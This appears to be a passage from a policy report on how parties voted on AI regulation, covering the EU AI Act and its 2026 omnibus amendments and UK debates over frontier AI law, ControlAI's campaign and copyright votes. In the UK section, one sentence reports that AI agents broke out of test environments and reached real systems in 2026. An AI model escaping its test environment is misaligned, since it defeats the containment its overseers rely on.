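On June 14, 2023, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and talks with the Council began that evening, Agence Europe reported. The position put duties on the developers of all "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. The EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA had about 490 seats between them, so some of the yes votes must have come from other groups. The main dispute that day was over surveillance. The European Conservative's *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act* describes a failed last-minute attempt by the EPP to let police use real-time biometric tracking.

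### France, Germany and Italy object

Two weeks later, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter against Parliament's version, saying its rules for foundation models would harm Europe's competitiveness. That spring, other executives had warned of extinction from AI.

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy took up the argument. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and had helped organise the executives' letter.

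Supporters of binding rules treated this as ordinary lobbying. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, said Mistral was defending its business, not the public interest. The start-ups and their allies replied that strict rules would entrench the American companies that could afford to comply. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made much the same case for "Little Tech" the following year, but in Europe three national governments backed the argument.

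The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The European Parliament announced the deal in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which listed safeguards on general-purpose AI first among the achievements. All developers of general-purpose models would have to respect copyright law and summarise their training data, and most would have to document their models. Stricter duties would apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

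Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers go well beyond those in SB 53.

Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk and covers large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble lists loss of human control and help with chemical and biological weapons as examples, so catastrophic risk entered the law under a name that also suited members who cared more about disinformation or discrimination.

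The governments got a threshold that seemed to exclude the European models of the time, lighter duties for most open models, and codes of practice that companies could help write, while Parliament got binding rules. Mistral's standing as a European alternative suffered in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. Some members who had negotiated the Act complained that the company had in effect been lobbying for American Big Tech.

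### The vote in March 2024

The parties largely agreed in the final vote on the Act. Among members who took part, 97 percent of the EPP, 99 percent of S&D, 91 percent of Greens/EFA and 90 percent of Renew voted for it. In the groups further right, 77 percent of Identity and Democracy and 64 percent of ECR also voted yes. Only The Left voted mainly against it.

The groups praised the AI Act for different reasons. Greens/EFA (2024) presented it as a protection for fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. In *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for world's first horizontal AI laws* (2024), Renew Europe promised that humans would be "in control of technology" and also expressed hopes for innovation and for exporting the European model of regulation.

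Members voted on the negotiated text as a single package, so the result does not measure support for the rules on systemic risk. A member could vote yes to support the ban on social scoring and pay little attention to the threshold for model training. Because catastrophic risk was one part of a large law with many other purposes, few members had a reason to vote against the law over it. In California, Scott Wiener took the opposite approach with SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe alone.

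### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus" on AI, a single law that would amend several others, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

Two committees backed a joint position in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The position delayed the high-risk rules to fixed dates and added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of people without their consent. The full Parliament approved it on March 26 by 569 to 45.

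Every group from S&D to ESN voted overwhelmingly for the text, but they split over amendments. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) records that every amendment from ECR, PfE or The Left that went to a roll call failed. Most of those from ECR and PfE won 189 to 220 votes, and those from The Left won 66 to 90. In one vote on when the rules should start to apply, all 181 participating members of ECR, PfE and ESN supported a PfE amendment, but only one EPP member joined them, and the amendment failed by 438 votes to 189.

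The EPP could have turned to the groups on its right if it had wanted to loosen the AI rules further. That same day, nearly all its members sided with ECR, PfE and ESN in a vote to open negotiations on a law about returning migrants who are in the EU illegally. That motion passed by 389 to 206, with 7 yes votes from S&D and 12 from Renew. On the AI rules, the EPP kept to the text it had negotiated with S&D and Renew, and the groups on the right voted for that text after their own amendments had lost.

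The EPP usually votes with S&D rather than PfE. EU Matrix, which tracks voting in the Parliament, calculates that the EPP has voted with S&D against PfE in about 57 percent of roll calls this term, and with PfE against S&D in about 15 percent. The EPP's voting on AI may therefore reflect a habit of working with the centre more than any special concern about AI.

### What changed by June

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a final text on May 7. The two committees approved it on June 2 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). Two weeks later, most of the right withdrew its support in the full Parliament, where ECR, PfE and ESN cast 33 yes votes, down from 182 in March.

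Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that PfE moved to reject the agreement just before the final vote and lost by 468 to 135. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, had announced that his group would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Renew, PfE and ESN also said the text did not go far enough. Greens/EFA and The Left objected for the opposite reason, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act.

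These statements are a poor guide to the votes. Renew agreed with PfE that the text was too timid, but 84 percent of its participating members voted yes and none voted no. Greens/EFA agreed with The Left that the EU had given in, yet 76 percent of its members voted yes, while 76 percent of The Left voted no. The ban on nudification probably helped persuade the Greens. Both groups praised the ban, which was a response to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

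Members also divided by country. Of the 73 French members who took part in June's vote, 7 voted yes, 9 voted no and 57 abstained, although 65 French members had voted for the original Act. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the French members of PfE refused to support the deal and that those of Renew and S&D largely abstained. French members also cast 11 of Renew's 12 abstentions in March. The French members are unlikely to have all had the same reason, since PfE wanted the Act cut back much further.

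The abstentions did not threaten the law, because Parliament, unlike California's legislature, counted only yes and no votes to decide whether it passed. A group in Parliament can therefore abstain to show that it dislikes a law without helping to defeat it.

### Measuring unity when members abstain

Party difference is the gap between two parties' shares of yes votes, so it counts an abstention the same as a no vote. In June, the difference between the EPP and PfE was 73 points, even though only 6 PfE members voted no. Political scientists who study the European Parliament often measure each group's unity instead, using an agreement index that Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland developed for votes with three options (yes, no and abstain).

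Let T be the number of members of a group who took part, and M the number who chose the group's most popular option, whether that was yes, no or abstention. The index is

(M − ½(T − M)) ÷ T

The index is the number of members who made the most common choice, minus half the number who chose otherwise, divided by the total who took part. It equals 1 if everyone made the same choice and 0 if the group split evenly between yes, no and abstain. In June 2026, 167 of the 168 participating EPP members made the same choice, so the group's index was (167 − 0.5) ÷ 168, or 0.99. In PfE, 51 of 77 abstained, so its index was (51 − 13) ÷ 77, or 0.49. In March, all 83 participating PfE members had voted yes, so its index was 1.

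The index measures how united a group is, but not how it voted or why it split. ESN scored 1 in June because all 22 of its participating members abstained. PfE's members agreed that the rules were too heavy but disagreed over whether to accept a partial improvement.

### Big Tech, start-ups and Brussels

Each side in the European debate said it was standing up to a different powerful group. In 2023, supporters of binding rules for AI models presented the rules as a check on large, mainly American companies. When the Greens and The Left spoke of blackmail in 2026, they were probably referring to American pressure too, since the Trump administration and US technology companies had both attacked EU digital rules.

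Conservatives spoke for European businesses and blamed the politicians who regulate them. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, the ECR Group complained of a gap between what the EPP and Renew say about business and how they vote. This is close to the elites-as-culprits frame, except that the culprits are the mainstream parties in Brussels and the remedy is fewer rules. The group had used the same theme after the committee vote in March, when it judged the compromise by what Europe needed to compete in the global AI race in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*.

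PfE tried to combine support for small firms with suspicion of foreign technology. One of its amendments in March had two parts. The first, which would have let small and medium-sized companies meet some of the high-risk duties in a simplified way, won 206 votes. The second, which would have limited this benefit to systems trained, or built on models trained, with computing power located in the EU, won 112. Almost half of those who supported the first part did not support the second, perhaps because many European start-ups build on American models.

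PfE also tried to delete the omnibus's changes to the article on who supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models. The Commission had proposed giving more of this work to its AI Office. The attempt failed by 443 votes to 195. Trying to delete the changes fits the group's hostility to EU power, though a member could also oppose them out of a belief that national authorities know local companies better.

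Members did not use the omnibus to reopen the debate about catastrophic risk. Articles 51 to 55 of the Act set out which models count as posing systemic risk and what their developers must do, and none of the amendments that members voted on separately in March concerned those articles. HowTheyVote.eu lists three main changes in the final law: the postponements, the ban on nudifying tools and child sexual abuse material, and an end to overlapping safety rules for machinery. Competitiveness dominated the debate, but members talked mostly about companies that use AI in products and services, and largely left the duties of frontier developers alone. In the American fight over preemption, by contrast, the frontier companies' own duties were a main target.

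The omnibus is now law. The Council was due to adopt it on June 29, and the text published by the European Parliament (2026) is that of a final, numbered EU regulation. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

### European opinion by party and income

Polls that break down European opinion on AI rules by party and income are harder to find than American ones, and the best evidence is from Germany. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reanalysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the pollster Forsa conducted for the federal government's press office on June 26–28, 2023. Forsa asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the EU's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. It also recorded income, education and voting intention.

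In a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers help predict others, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. Whether people had heard of the rules depended mainly on their interest in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Those who saw AI chiefly as a risk appeared to form their views along more ideological lines than those who saw it chiefly as an opportunity.

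This seems to conflict with the seven-country experiment, which found no link between ideology and support for regulation, but that study did not measure politics by voting intention. German voters may also have been reacting to the EU as much as to AI, since the survey took place two weeks after Parliament's first vote.

Cremaschi and colleagues sorted voting intention into left, right and other, so they probably grouped supporters of the Christian Democrats with those of Alternative for Germany. In the European Parliament, those parties sit in the EPP and ESN, and in June 2026 one group voted for the omnibus while the other abstained. The researchers' model also lets politics influence views on AI but not the reverse, so it cannot detect people who choose a party because of their views on technology.

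The model included income and education, but the main findings about attitudes to regulation concern politics and age, which is weak evidence against a strong class divide in Germany. The survey is from 2023, before the omnibus, so it cannot show whether voters of any party wanted the Act loosened.

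## How has AI risk united or divided the parties in the UK?

The main disagreement over frontier AI at Westminster is between ministers and backbenchers, and it has outlasted a change of government. Conservative and Labour ministers have both relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, while MPs and peers from most parties have asked for binding rules. By early December 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit, the UK still had no law on frontier AI.

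### From Bletchley to December 2026

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government got 28 countries and the EU to sign a declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. He set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models that companies choose to share. It cannot demand access to a model or stop its release.

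Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech repeated the aim in vaguer words, but no bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright.

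Ministers have since given different reasons for waiting. In December 2025 the science department said existing rules already regulated AI, according to CARE (2025), a Christian campaign group. The next month a minister told the House of Lords that Britain could best protect itself by leading the world in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). In February Lord Leong, a government whip, promised to legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

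Over the summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real systems. On September 7, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that established security practices would almost certainly have prevented the incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He announced no frontier AI bill, but pointed to £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and incident response, and said no country could address the risks alone.

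At the Labour Party conference later that month, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. In the main British test case, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. UK copyright law therefore does little to restrict models that are trained abroad and sold in Britain.

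Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, sounds much more worried. On November 30 he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the compact, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage the risks. A British law could require both now, but the government wants an international agreement first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

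Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on December 6 that if Britain passed an AI law and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, it would have rules with nobody to apply them to. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, days after the head of MI6 called for such testing to become the norm. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, also reports that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

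The fear that regulation would drive AI companies away is reasonable, since AISI's access depends on their goodwill and Britain is a fairly small market. But companies also have reason to bluff. Sam Altman threatened to leave the EU and dropped the threat within days, though the EU is a much larger market than Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

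None of these ministers called the danger a hoax or the work of an elite. Much of the warning in Britain comes from the state, including the heads of MI5 and MI6, as well as AISI, which briefed Burnham by letter. British politicians can therefore repeat it without vouching for a technology executive. No British party leader has given a partisan cue against it like the one Trump gave in September.

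### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, the nonprofit opposed to superintelligence, has briefed British politicians individually since late 2024 and asks them to sign a statement. The statement, published in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, uses the elites-as-messengers frame, beginning with a citation of "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" on the risk of extinction. Signatories praise specialised AI and ask the government to keep "its promise" of binding regulation, without blaming anyone.

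By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on a Westminster bill. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three staff members did most of the work, in more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. The post was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, so its praise for the campaign deserves some caution, but the signatories' names are public.

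ControlAI's undated list includes 44 MPs but not their parties, so the table uses the party each MP represented at the 2024 election. The table omits one MP each from two Northern Irish parties, Alliance and the SDLP.

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on ControlAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
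| Reform UK | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |

Labour has the most signatories, but the smallest parties are by far the most supportive. Labour's share would probably be higher if ministers were free to sign a statement that criticises their own government. Several Labour signatories, such as John McDonnell and Nadia Whittome, are on the party's left, which is deeply suspicious of large companies, yet the text they signed relies on testimony from chief executives. Conservative support looks quite different in the House of Lords, where at least 15 of the party's peers signed, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. Supporting an unusual cause is less risky for peers because they don't face voters or depend on their party for a seat.

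The campaign led to two short debates in the Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", and quoted the head of MI5 in his question. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second by asking about an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Debates of this type end without a vote.

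In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, critical infrastructure or national security. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The Commons passed the bill in June, without a vote at the last stage, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government's description of the bill in November listed tougher duties for essential services and data centres, but no power to shut down AI.

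Sobel tried again on September 8 with a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories. The signatories called superintelligence a "national and international security threat", language that a Conservative former minister and a Labour socialist could both accept. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

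### Why signatures have not produced a law

ControlAI wrote the text of Sobel's bill, which he introduced under the Ten Minute Rule. The rule gives a backbencher little more than a short speech. The Commons set the bill's second reading for Friday, November 13, but bills introduced this way normally queue behind other backbench bills. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law because Parliament lacks time.

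Two climate campaigns that lgonza compares with ControlAI's had different results. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion calling for a climate law. The government put a bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. Zero Hour has won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers since 2020 for its Climate and Nature Bill, but no government has adopted the bill and it is not law. ControlAI has the support of about a quarter as many MPs as Zero Hour, so even a fourfold increase might achieve nothing unless ministers changed their minds.

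MPs can take control of the timetable from the government, as they did over Brexit in 2019. That requires members of the governing party to vote against their leaders on procedure, which is a much more hostile act than signing a statement about a promise in their own manifesto.

Industry has concentrated on ministers, who control the parliamentary timetable. By lgonza's count from official disclosures, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings at the science department, more than all non-industry groups combined. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the count does not show what anyone asked for. But a minister who worries about losing access to AI models will have heard that concern from the companies that could withhold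 them.

Select committees, which examine policy but cannot legislate, have added to the pressure. In September the joint committee on human rights demanded a comprehensive AI bill, The News International reported in *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reports and any power to stop a release. The committee disagrees with Reynolds particularly about access, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release.

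### The copyright votes of 2025

Parliament pushed the government much harder over copyright. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, tried to amend the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill to make the companies reveal whose work they had used. The Lords defeated the government on her amendments five times.

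| Lords vote, 2025 | For Kidron's amendment | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 145 | 126 | 19 |
| May 12 | 272 | 125 | 147 |
| May 19 | 289 | 118 | 171 |
| June 2 | 242 | 116 | 126 |
| June 4 | 221 | 116 | 105 |

Conservative, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers supplied the large majorities in May and June. The Commons, where Labour had a big majority, rejected the amendment each time, by 297 to 168 on May 14 and by 195 to 124 on May 22. The Lords gave way on June 11. The final Act required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but it put no disclosure duty on the companies.

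The peers did better than that outcome suggests, because the government has not created the exemption it proposed. At the 2026 Labour conference, Narayan relied on the law that the artists had fought to keep when he said that frontier training was illegal in Britain, and he used this as a reason to refuse what another campaign was asking for.

Kidron's supporters used something close to the elites-as-culprits frame, in which rich technology companies were taking artists' work without paying. This could appeal to Conservatives as a defence of property and to the left as a defence of workers against large corporations. More than 400 people, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, signed a letter backing Kidron, and newspapers campaigned on their front pages. Industry voices usually dominate British coverage of AI, but publishers own a great deal of copyrighted text and so had their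 own money at stake.

Catastrophic risk has no such victims yet, and several of the companies' chief executives have signed warnings about it, which makes them harder to portray as villains. Artists were also defending an existing right, whereas safety campaigners want a new regulator or ban. Kidron asked only for disclosure, much less than Sobel's bill demands.

Framing may still have mattered less than having a bill to amend. Peers could use Kidron's amendments to the government's data bill to force ministers to respond. Campaigners on frontier AI had no comparable bill until the cyber bill reached its later stages in 2026, and the two January debates could not end in a vote. Many of the same people were involved in both efforts. Kidron signed ControlAI's statement, as did Camrose and Lord Clement-Jones, who led on the data bill for the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats respectively.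 Kidron and Clement-Jones also tabled a probing amendment to the cyber bill, meant to make ministers clarify whether its rules cover AI models (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

Governments are also easy to defeat in the Lords. Labour held only about a quarter of the seats there in 2025, and governments of both parties often lose votes. The copyright campaign's framing won the support of 289 peers, but the Commons has the final say. The campaign needed Labour MPs to rebel there, and hardly any did.

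### What British voters think

In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, 87 percent of British adults supported a law requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans. Only 9 percent trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. ControlAI chose the subject, and few people object to safety when a question mentions no trade-off. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which made people choose, the preference for safety over innovation was among the strongest in the UK.

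It is hard to find British polls that split opinion on catastrophic risk by party, education or social grade, the pollsters' usual measure of class, which is based on the occupation of a household's main earner. The nearest evidence concerns AI in general. In a survey of about 3,500 people in late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 percent two years earlier. People on low incomes tended to see less benefit in the technology, as they do in the United States.

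*UK Compass* found anger at billionaires among both Green and Reform supporters. This is the clearest evidence about the parties, but a Reform MP who shares that anger could still vote for or against model testing.

### Where the parties stand

Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto, and its prime minister warns of a tipping point, but its business secretary rejects a law. Change is most likely to come from Labour backbenchers, because they can appeal to the manifesto promise and many already have.

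In government, the Conservatives founded AISI and chose voluntary testing. Conservative peers have since been among the strongest supporters of both ControlAI and the copyright amendments. Few Conservative MPs are on ControlAI's list, which suggests that the peers' support reflects their individual concerns more than party policy.

The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto called for a regulatory framework for AI covering every sector, so the party supports regulation more than having one MP on the list suggests. Clement-Jones has pressed for regulation in the Lords for years. The Greens asked in 2024 for a precautionary approach aligned with Europe's, and all four MPs they elected that year signed ControlAI's statement.

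Reform UK is the hardest party to predict. Its 2024 programme proposed no rules for frontier AI, and in 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and other websites, on free-speech grounds. It may well object to an AI regulator too. But most of its supporters want billionaires restrained, and it has no stake in Labour's wish to stay on good terms with American companies. If Reform did turn against frontier AI companies, it could make opposing them more popular with its own voters, but it could also give Labour and Green MPs a reason not to join in.
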